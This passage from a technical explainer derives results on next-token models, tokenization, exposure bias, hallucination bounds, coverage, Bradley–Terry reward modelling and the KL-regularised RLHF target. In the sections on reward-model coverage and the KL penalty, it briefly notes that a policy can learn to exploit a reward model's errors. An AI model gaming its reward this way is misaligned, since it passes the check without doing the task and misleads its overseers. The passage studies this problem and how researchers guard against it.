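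In both cases, the next-token model lacks the total probability of all texts that share a prefix. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows when this total is easy to compute. Texts with the same prefix are next to each other in alphabetical order. If a program can compute the cumulative probability of all texts up to a given point in that order, subtracting two such values gives the probability of a prefix. Dividing the probability of a prefix plus one token by that of the prefix alone then gives the probability of that next token. The paper uses this to turn a compressor into an efficient next-token model. For the satisfiability texts, the cumulative probability must also be hard to compute.

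Lin and colleagues describe two other kinds of model that avoid the limit. An energy-based model scores whole texts without requiring the scores to sum to one. It can represent the satisfiability texts, but there is no efficient way to sample from it. A hybrid version uses a learned factor to correct an ordinary language model's probabilities, which slightly improved perplexity on all three datasets tested. A latent-variable model generates hidden tokens before the visible text. It could generate two primes in the hidden part and then print their product, but computing the probability of a visible text would require summing over every hidden string that could have led to it.

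Reasoning models also write tokens that users often don't see, but they write them after the prompt. Once a user has supplied the number to factor, the hidden tokens only add computation. That helps with many problems, but if factoring is hard, no polynomial amount of computation will be enough.

These are worst-case results, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether they affect most easily checked languages or only some. They matter for fine-tuning because developers often want to restrict an existing model's distribution to replies that pass a check. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient next-token model and an efficient check for which no efficient next-token model has the same support as the restricted distribution. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the more general point that conditioning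 exactly on a property of the whole text, or finding the most probable text, can be hard even when every next-token probability is easy to compute.

### Every output keeps some probability

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a language model fits best when the target distribution does too. This is mostly an advantage in pretraining, because the loss on any new text is finite. The drawback is that implausible tokens also get some probability, and most deployed systems have to exclude them when sampling.

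The consequences are worse when the target contains zeros. Suppose reply D to the toy prompt is wrong. The filtered model, which is the original model conditioned on a correct reply, gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158 and gives D zero. Any softmax model gives D some probability, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the divergence useless as a training objective, because every standard language model gets the same value.

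### No probability leaks into endless texts

A language model is tight if none of its probability goes to infinite strings. Let e(t) be the chance that a text ends at step t if it has not ended before. The chance that it never ends is the product of 1 − e(t) over all t. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the model is tight if and only if some e(t) equals 1 or the sum of all the e(t) is infinite.

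A positive chance of stopping at every step therefore does not guarantee that a text will end. In one of the paper's examples, a small recurrent network, the chance of stopping after t tokens is 1/(e^t + 1), or 0.5, 0.27, 0.12 and so on. It shrinks so fast that 30 percent of texts run forever. In another, the chance at step t is 1/(t + 1), which also approaches zero but slowly enough that every text ends with probability one, although the average length is infinite.

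Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The final vector stays within a bounded region however long the text grows, so the end token's score can fall only a limited amount below the others. The chance of stopping at each step therefore always exceeds some constant c > 0, and the chance of continuing past n tokens is at most (1 − c)^n.

The assumption therefore holds for transformers, but the theorem does not give a value for c. If c were one in a billion, the average text could still run to a billion tokens, and developers set a maximum length anyway. Top-p sampling can also void the guarantee that text ends, because it may remove the end token at every step of a repetitive loop.

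### One text has one token sequence

The chain rule gives the probability of a token sequence, but several token sequences can spell the same string. DeepSeek's tokenizer splits "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K, but eight single letters would spell it too. There are 2^7 = 128 ways to split an eight-letter string, and the string's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the splits that use only tokens in the vocabulary.

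Training uses only the tokenizer's own way of splitting each text into tokens, so a trained model assigns very little probability to the alternative splits. The reported loss leaves out this probability and is therefore slightly too high. If the alternatives add 1 percent to a text's probability, the correction is 0.01 nats for the entire text. An exact calculation would in general need a separate run of the network for each possible split, and the number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

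When the assumption fails at the end of a prompt, the consequences are worse. Many vocabularies contain " chocolate" as one token that includes the preceding space. If a user types "I really like" and then a space, the tokenizer makes that final space a separate token, which rarely comes before an ordinary word in training text. The model may therefore continue differently than it would have without the space. Software can fix this by removing the prompt's last token and sampling only continuations that begin with the deleted characters.

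Tokens also hide the spelling of words. When Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek-V3 model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 first spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### Accuracy on true prefixes carries over to the model's own

Researchers call training on true prefixes teacher forcing. When the model generates text, the prefix instead consists of its own earlier tokens, and this mismatch is called exposure bias. The usual concern is that errors accumulate. If only one reply is right and each token is wrong with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent.

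The calculation is correct, but its premises are strict, since most prompts have many acceptable replies and a writer can correct a mistake. The size of the per-token error also matters. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the data and the model over whole texts is the sum of the per-token divergences on true prefixes. An average of 0.0001 nats per token over 200 tokens adds up to 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most 10 percentage points between real texts and the model's own. At 0.01 nats per token, as in the 87 percent example, the total is 2 nats and the inequality gives no useful bound. Teacher forcing is therefore harmless if the model is accurate enough, but long texts require very high accuracy.

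Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, object that the accumulation argument understates the problem with next-token prediction. The argument assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well, in which case software could check its output and backtrack after an error. They argue that on some tasks teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to predict the next token well in the first place.

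The test case is a star-shaped graph, with d separate paths running outward from a central node. The model receives a list of the graph's connections in random order, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. The path is trivial to find by working backwards from the goal, since each node has only one predecessor. If the model works forwards, only the first step is difficult, because it has to choose among the d paths. After that, each node has one successor, which the model can look up in the list without considering the goal.

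Teacher forcing gives the model the correct first step while it learns the later ones, so the model can fit nearly every token with the lookup alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Once the model has learned this cheat, only the first step still provides training signal. To predict that token correctly, the model would have to learn the whole backward search at once, because learning part of it doesn't lower the loss.

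They trained transformers and a different architecture, Mamba, on 200,000 such graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about one time in d, no better than choosing a path at random. When they supplied a random first step, nearly all the models followed that path to its end, as the explanation predicts. Training on reversed paths largely solved the problem, even for models trained from scratch. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also largely solved it, but only on some of the easier graphs.

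The experiment shows that the objective can fail on a task the architecture can learn. It is less clear how far this result extends. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examines the task and describes the extension to more complex planning as a conjecture. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models solve the star task reliably if they learn to predict tokens from any part of the text instead of always from left to right. Changing the order of prediction is therefore enough, without changing the data or the likelihood principle. Bachmann and Nagarajan also note that their result does not contradict proofs that next-token models can learn hard tasks from worked solutions. In the star task, the worked solution would be the reversed path, which the training text never shows before the answer. A reasoning model that first wrote out the path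 backwards would not have to guess.

### Why a well-fitted base model makes factual errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a language model would have to state some falsehoods even if every text in its training collection were true and the model fitted those texts as well as the data allowed. The argument applies to any method of fitting a distribution to text, whether or not the method works token by token.

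Some facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, and nobody can infer them from anything else. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Alan Turing devised an estimator that uses this share as the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone whose birthday has not appeared. So about 20 percent of new birthday statements would give a date the model cannot know. A model that fits the data well gives dates about as often as the data does. When it doesn't know a birthday, it can only guess one of 365 days, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

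The later paper by Kalai and colleagues adds prompts and the option of replying "I don't know". If N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose prompt receives a factual answer only once, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a prompt, then with at least 99 percent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion examples and s = 0.2, the two middle terms add up to about 0.01, so if δ is zero, the model is wrong at least 19 percent of the time. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8 percent.

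The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It covers the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and equals the difference between how often they occur in the data and how often the model produces them. If these replies make up 70 percent of the data but only 60 percent of the model's output, multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly above one, and rescaling, would lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor has magnitude δ, so δ = 0 at a minimum of the loss, provided the model's parameters allow this kind of adjustment. Low loss therefore leads to calibration, which leads to errors.

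The bound comes from using the language model as a classifier, which can be done with any language model by calling a statement valid when its probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. For unknown birthdays, the classifier can do no better than chance, an error rate of one half, so practically every date the model gives is wrong. The theorem also covers misspecified models such as the trigram model, whose errors have nothing to do with rare facts.

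A system can avoid errors by looking up answers in a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it then fits the distribution of text badly. The argument also gives no reason to expect errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that it does not explain invented references to books and articles, since real references tend to appear more than once.

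*Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training data is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it. A second form avoids this by assuming some regularity in the probabilities. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that counting the facts that appear only once in a well-calibrated model's training data gives an estimate of its rate of false statements.

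*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the prediction in controlled simulations. The rate of false statements started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the collection, halved the rate in some cases but also increased the miscalibration and the KL divergence, as the bound requires. The trade-off between fit and factual accuracy on rare facts probably applies to large models too, but the specific numbers do not, because the collections were tiny and the theory assumes each fact has a single wording and no clues to its answer.

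### The coverage principle

Maximum likelihood also achieves something that the loss does not show. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a quantity they call the coverage profile. Let p be the distribution of the data and q the model. For a number N of at least 1,

Cov_N = the probability, for a prompt x and a reply y drawn from the data, that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

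Despite the name, lower values are better. Cov_100 = 0.05 means that 5 percent of the data's replies are at least a hundred times less probable under the model than they should be.

Forward KL is the average of ln(p/q), while the coverage profile describes how often that logarithm is very large, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose one model spends half its probability on nonsense and gives every real reply exactly half the probability it should have. Its KL is ln 2 = 0.69, and its Cov_1000 is zero. A second model makes 5 percent of the real replies about 22,000 times too improbable and slightly overweights the rest. Its KL is lower, at 0.45, but its Cov_1000 is 0.05. Someone who can check replies can compensate for the first model's defect by drawing twice as many, but would need to draw about 22,000 times as many to compensate for the replies that the second model makes too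 improbable.

Coverage therefore matters after pretraining. In Best-of-N sampling, the model generates N replies and the one with the highest reward is kept. If correct replies have a total probability of 1/N, then N draws include at least one about 63 percent of the time. If the probability is much lower, they almost never do. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. Reinforcement learning similarly depends on coverage because it can only strengthen correct replies that the model sometimes produces, although the theory there is less complete. The data must also contain good replies. If 10 percent of the replies in the data are correct and Cov_{N/10} is 0.01, the error of Best-of-N can reach about 10 percent.

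A low KL guarantees good coverage, because Cov_N is at most KL / ln(N/e) when N is greater than e. But this KL is measured over whole replies and generally grows with their length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token reply has a KL of 20, and the bound falls to 0.1 only when N reaches about e^201. If coverage were that poor, sampling several replies would be pointless.

The main theorem shows that maximum likelihood does much better than this. It assumes that the n training replies are independent draws and that the model family contains their distribution. Let M(a) be the number of models needed to represent the whole family to within a, meaning that every model in it has a representative whose log-probability for every reply differs by at most a. Then for N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − η and up to a constant factor, the model with the highest likelihood satisfies

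Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) × min over a of [ ln M(a)/n + a ] + [ ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/η) ]/n

where c is a fixed constant. The length of the replies does not appear explicitly. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second depends on the family only at a very coarse resolution, since it treats two models as the same if their log-probabilities are within c ln N of each other. For a simple family in which the scores are linear functions of fixed features, length enters the bound only through a logarithm, whereas the KL can grow in proportion to it.

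The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. When a model gives a training reply 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that reply is ln N nats lower than the true distribution's. A model with poor coverage does this on many replies, so its total deficit is large. It could offset the deficit only by giving other training replies more probability than the true distribution does, and this gain is limited because its probabilities must add up to one. The true distribution belongs to the family and would have a higher likelihood, so the model with poor coverage cannot be the maximum.

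KL and Cov_N can differ greatly when a reply is rare. Suppose a prompt has two replies, one with probability 0.001, and the training data contains a hundred examples. The rare reply has a 0.90 probability of not appearing in the data, in which case maximum likelihood assigns it probability zero. The KL is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001 for every N above about 1.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task whose true distribution they knew. The trained models' KL grew in proportion to reply length, while their coverage stayed the same. During training, KL fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. For small N, the two measures were about equally good at predicting how often at least one of N replies would be correct. For large N, coverage was the better predictor, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best one to sample from.

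That result is consistent with the evidence that base models with equal loss perform about equally well, because that evidence came from ordinary benchmarks rather than from many draws per question. But it gives developers a reason not to choose a starting point for reinforcement learning by loss alone. They can't always use coverage instead, because it depends on the true probability of each reply, which nobody knows for human text. In distillation, the teacher model supplies those probabilities. For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose tournaments between candidate models, and in the graph task this method selected better checkpoints than choosing the lowest KL did.

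The theorem also describes the exact maximum of the likelihood, which real training only approaches. For the linear family, Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent, taking one step per reply in a single pass over the data, can produce a model whose coverage worsens in proportion to reply length. This happens because gradients are much larger for some prompts than others, so no single step size works for all of them. Dividing each step by a measure of the gradient's size removes the dependence on length, and Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, does something loosely similar.

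## Turning human comparisons into a reward

Developers also fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, but they fit it to annotators' choices between two replies instead of to text. Picking the better of two replies is easier than writing an ideal one.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The likelihood comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the gap between the two scores:

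P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2))) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

This is a softmax over two scores, and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a preference probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess follow the same curve on a different scale, with a reward gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

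The log-likelihood adds up, over all comparisons, the log-probability of the choice that the annotator made:

log-likelihood(r) = Σ_i ln σ( r(x_i, chosen reply) − r(x_i, rejected reply) )

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two replies and 73 prefer reply 1. If reply 1's score is higher than reply 2's by d, the log-likelihood is 73 ln σ(d) + 27 ln σ(−d). This is −69.3 at d = 0, −58.3 at d = 1 and −66.7 at d = 2. The maximum is at d = ln(73/27) = 0.99, where the predicted share equals the observed share. Similarly, pretraining settles where predicted probabilities match frequencies in the text. Each comparison pushes the chosen reply's score up, and the rejected reply's score down, by the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. When d = 1, that probability is 0.27 if the higher-scored reply is chosen and 0.73 if it is rejected.

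Developers usually build the network by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. If the rest of the network stays fixed, fitting the new layer is a logistic regression on the difference between the vectors the network produces for the two replies, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. In practice, training changes all the parameters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percent, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 percent.

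### Reward has no natural zero

Adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt does not change the differences between their scores, so the likelihood stays the same. The constant can differ between prompts because annotators only compare replies to the same prompt. A reply that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a reply that scores 1 on another, and a score of zero does not mean that a reply is neutral. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

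The unit of the scores is not arbitrary in this way, because doubling all the scores would turn a predicted 73 percent into 88 percent and change the likelihood.

### When every comparison goes one way

If reply 1 wins all five of its comparisons with reply 2, the log-likelihood is 5 ln σ(d), which keeps rising as the score gap d grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, calls this a faithful summary of the likelihood but rarely a satisfactory prediction, since five wins do not justify a win probability of one. Under the general condition Lester Ford gave in 1957, the scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the replies into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other.

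RLHF datasets often contain a single comparison per pair, so they fail this condition almost everywhere. If the network could score every reply independently, it would drive nearly all the gaps to infinity. Shared parameters prevent much of this, because raising one reply's score also raises the scores of similar replies, some of which lost. Stopping early helps too, and Bai and colleagues typically made only one pass over the data. (The problem returns in direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy itself to the comparisons.)

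Statisticians can also penalize large scores or, as Glickman describes, add a small number δ of imaginary wins to each side of every pair. With δ = 0.5, the five wins become 5.5 against 0.5, so the predicted probability is 0.92 and the score gap is 2.4. Choosing δ means judging how much evidence a single comparison provides. One win implies a 75 percent chance of winning again at δ = 0.5 and a 99 percent chance at δ = 1/98.

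### Noise and coverage

The model relies on three assumptions: all annotators judge replies on the same scale of quality, departures from that scale are noise of a particular form, and the comparisons cover the replies the policy will later produce. Quality here means whatever annotators prefer, and they may prefer some text because it is familiar.

The logistic form follows if annotators perceive each reply's score plus an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as the special case in which that distribution's scale is one. Normally distributed errors give the older model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. If the logistic and normal curves both give the stronger reply a 73 percent chance of winning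 at a score gap of 1, they differ by only one percentage point at a gap of 2. At a gap of 5, the weaker reply wins one comparison in 150 under the logistic curve and about one in 970 under the normal curve. Ordinary comparison data provide little evidence about which curve is right at such large gaps.

The logistic curve predicts choices well when data are plentiful. Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices on held-out data and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) emphasizes ranking replies correctly and proposes ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several replies, but an objective that weighs reward against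 a penalty also depends on the size of the differences in reward.

Coverage is a more serious problem, because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards replies that score higher than most of those the annotators compared. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored highly. On a test question about how US presidential elections work, the reward models scored a confident answer with subtle errors much higher than an admission of ignorance. They may have failed so badly because people had written both answers, while the training comparisons contained only replies written by models. A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, so Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons of replies from updated policies roughly every week.

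### How often annotators agree

The early RLHF papers reported that people often disagreed when comparing outputs. Stiennon and colleagues found that hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues reported only about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, but only 61.7 percent when combining the two into one overall preference.

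The Bradley–Terry model predicts some disagreement between annotators. If two annotators each pick the better reply with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs are equally hard, 73 percent agreement corresponds to p = 0.84, or a reward gap of about 1.65. But agreement would also be 73 percent if 84 percent of annotators always preferred reply 1 and the other 16 percent always preferred reply 2, so we cannot tell from the agreement rate whether annotators are unsure or want different things.

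### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students.

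For example, suppose that 80 percent of customers are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units. Including the information raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80 percent of comparisons favor the reply without it, so the reply that includes it gets a fitted reward that is lower by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This happens because the comparisons record which reply each customer prefers, but not how strongly.

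With two replies, the one that the majority prefers gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, the fitted rewards rank replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two groups of annotators compare three replies. They compare each pair equally often and always pick the reply they value more.

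| Reply | Utility, group 1 (60%) | Utility, group 2 (40%) | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |

Reply A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, yet B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that B beats A in 58 percent of comparisons, but the true figure is 40 percent. More data would not correct this, because no three scores can reproduce all the win rates.

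The gradient of the likelihood is zero at its maximum, which requires each reply's predicted win rates against the others to add up to its observed ones. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores must rank the replies by average win rate. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs developers choose to compare, and A would rank above B if they compared only those two.

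No fitting method can, in general, recover average utility from comparisons that record only which reply each annotator prefers. Suppose all annotators value reply A at 0, while half value reply B at 3 and the other half value it at −1. B's average is 1, so B is the better reply. If the two halves instead value B at 1 and −3, its average is −1 and A is better. Half the annotators prefer B in both cases, so the data are identical.

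Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if the deviations from average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every reply, then under mild conditions the fitted rewards rank replies by average utility. This ranking can fail when some replies, like A, divide people more than others do. Average utility isn't always the better standard, since it gives most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences. However, under the Borda count, annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting what they prefer.

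Someone who only slightly prefers reply B to reply A will sometimes pick A, so noisy choices carry some information about strength of preference. Assuming that people always pick the reply they value more is pessimistic because it leaves out this information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a separate Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a number β that sets how strongly differences in utility affect choices. At β = 5, a user who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time.

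If each user gives only one comparison, there is some population for which no training method achieves more than 39 percent of the best possible average utility. In the worst case, RLHF achieves at most about 20 percent. When training must also keep the policy close to a reference model, the possible loss grows exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if developers sample the two replies in a pair in a correlated way. Typical populations may lose far less than these worst cases.

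### Testing for a single scale

A single scale with independent noise implies a pattern that researchers can check without knowing the shape of the noise. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The two-group example violates this pattern because B beats C every time but A beats C only 60 percent of the time.

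Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this test to the choices of seven open-weight language models on four tasks. The tasks ranged from comparing city populations to moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. They rejected the single scale in nearly all cases, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order of the options fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

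They then fitted mixtures, in which each choice comes from one of several rankings. Fitting the human answers to the moral dilemmas required the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings. For some models, such as Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking, so a mixture cannot explain all the violations. The rejections concern choices made by AI models, so they are most relevant to reward models that developers train on AI judgements.

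*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that when several people scored the same reply, their scores often formed clusters or sat at opposite extremes instead of varying slightly around a mean.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

The simplest extension gives each annotator a multiplier on the reward gap, as Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) do in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. At a gap of 1, an annotator with a multiplier of 2 picks the better reply 88 percent of the time, and one with a multiplier of 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time. Small multipliers can represent careless annotators and negative multipliers can represent adversarial ones, but every choice still counts as right or wrong according to a single shared ranking.

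Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a network to output a distribution of rewards for each reply, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities for ten possible values. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 187 prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave.

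| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-value distribution, both, mean reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value distribution, both, pessimistic reward | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A reply's pessimistic reward is the value that its reward has only a 1 percent chance of falling below. A helpful but harmful reply does well by one criterion and badly by the other, so its reward distribution is wide and its pessimistic reward is low. Learning a distribution helped only once the researchers used its spread in this way.

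Comparisons alone determine such distributions poorly. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. In their experiments, a mean-and-variance model did about as well as plain Bradley–Terry, and its means and spreads were strongly correlated.

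Their remedy is to label some individual replies by whether they clear a low and a high threshold of quality. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply clears the first with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.50, its reward must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With training data from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, accuracy on the RewardBench test rose from 79.4 percent for Bradley–Terry to between 79.9 and 83.8 percent, depending on the source of the labels. The labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so part of the gain may come from what those models had already learned. But with another training set and a different test, one of the new variants reached only 58.2 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for Bradley–Terry.

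If annotators fall into distinct groups, a mixture is the natural model. *MiCRo* (2025) uses one with a separate Bradley–Terry reward for each hidden subgroup. But the groups cannot always be identified from pairwise comparisons. If half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, so pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden annotator types requires rankings of three or more replies.

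In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) set a more modest goal that pairwise comparisons can support. They aim to learn a set of reward functions in which the share that scores a reply higher than its alternative matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Roughly 1/ε functions can bring the average error down to ε, without any record of which annotator gave which answer. Each function leads to its own policy, so developers still have to decide which policy a given user gets.

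## Reward with a KL penalty defines a target distribution

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy to write replies that score well. The simplest objective is the average reward alone. Suppose the reward model gives replies A, B, C and D to the toy prompt scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Moving probability from any other reply to D raises the average, so the best policy always replies D and has an average reward of 2. The reference model, which gives the four replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, has an average reward of 0.55.

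RLHF subtracts a penalty from the average reward. For a single prompt, the objective for a policy q is

J(q) = E_q[r] − β KL(q || π_ref)

where E_q[r] is the average reward of replies drawn from q. Training maximises the average of J over many prompts. The reference model is often the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers include the penalty because a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty also prevents the collapse onto a single reply, which would occur even with a perfect reward.

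### Deriving the target

Both terms of J are averages over replies drawn from q:

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / π_ref(y) )

Taking −β outside gives a single sum:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) [ ln( q(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move into the denominator of the fraction:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This would be a KL divergence if the products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) added up to one. They add up to some other number, the normaliser Z, and dividing them by Z gives the target distribution:

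target(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing each product by Z × target(y), and taking ln Z out of the sum, gives

J(q) = β ( ln Z − KL(q || target) )

Z does not depend on q, so maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the target. J reaches its maximum, β ln Z, only when q equals the target. This divergence from the target is different from the one in the penalty, which measures distance from the reference model. Dymetman stresses that the identity holds for every q. Therefore, among the distributions a particular network can express, the one with the highest J is closest to the target in reverse KL.

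Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt rescales Z but leaves the target unchanged. This is convenient because human comparisons don't determine that constant. The scale of the rewards matters only relative to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β.

Z also cancels when we compare two replies:

target(y_1) / target(y_2) = ( π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2) ) × exp( (r(y_1) − r(y_2)) / β )

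Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y_1) − r(y_2)) is the odds that an annotator prefers reply 1 to reply 2. At β = 1, the target therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by the annotators' odds. D's reward is 2 higher than A's, so annotators prefer D 88 percent of the time, which is odds of 7.4 to 1. D is a tenth as likely as A under the reference model, so it is 0.74 times as likely as A under the target. At β = 0.25, the annotators' odds are raised to the fourth power, and D is about 300 times as likely as A under the target.

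### How the penalty strength changes the target

At β = 1, the four products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82, 0.15 × 2.72 = 0.41 and 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37. Their sum is Z = 2.09, and dividing each product by Z gives the second row of the table. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
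| 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.856 | 1.85 | 2.25 | 1.29 |
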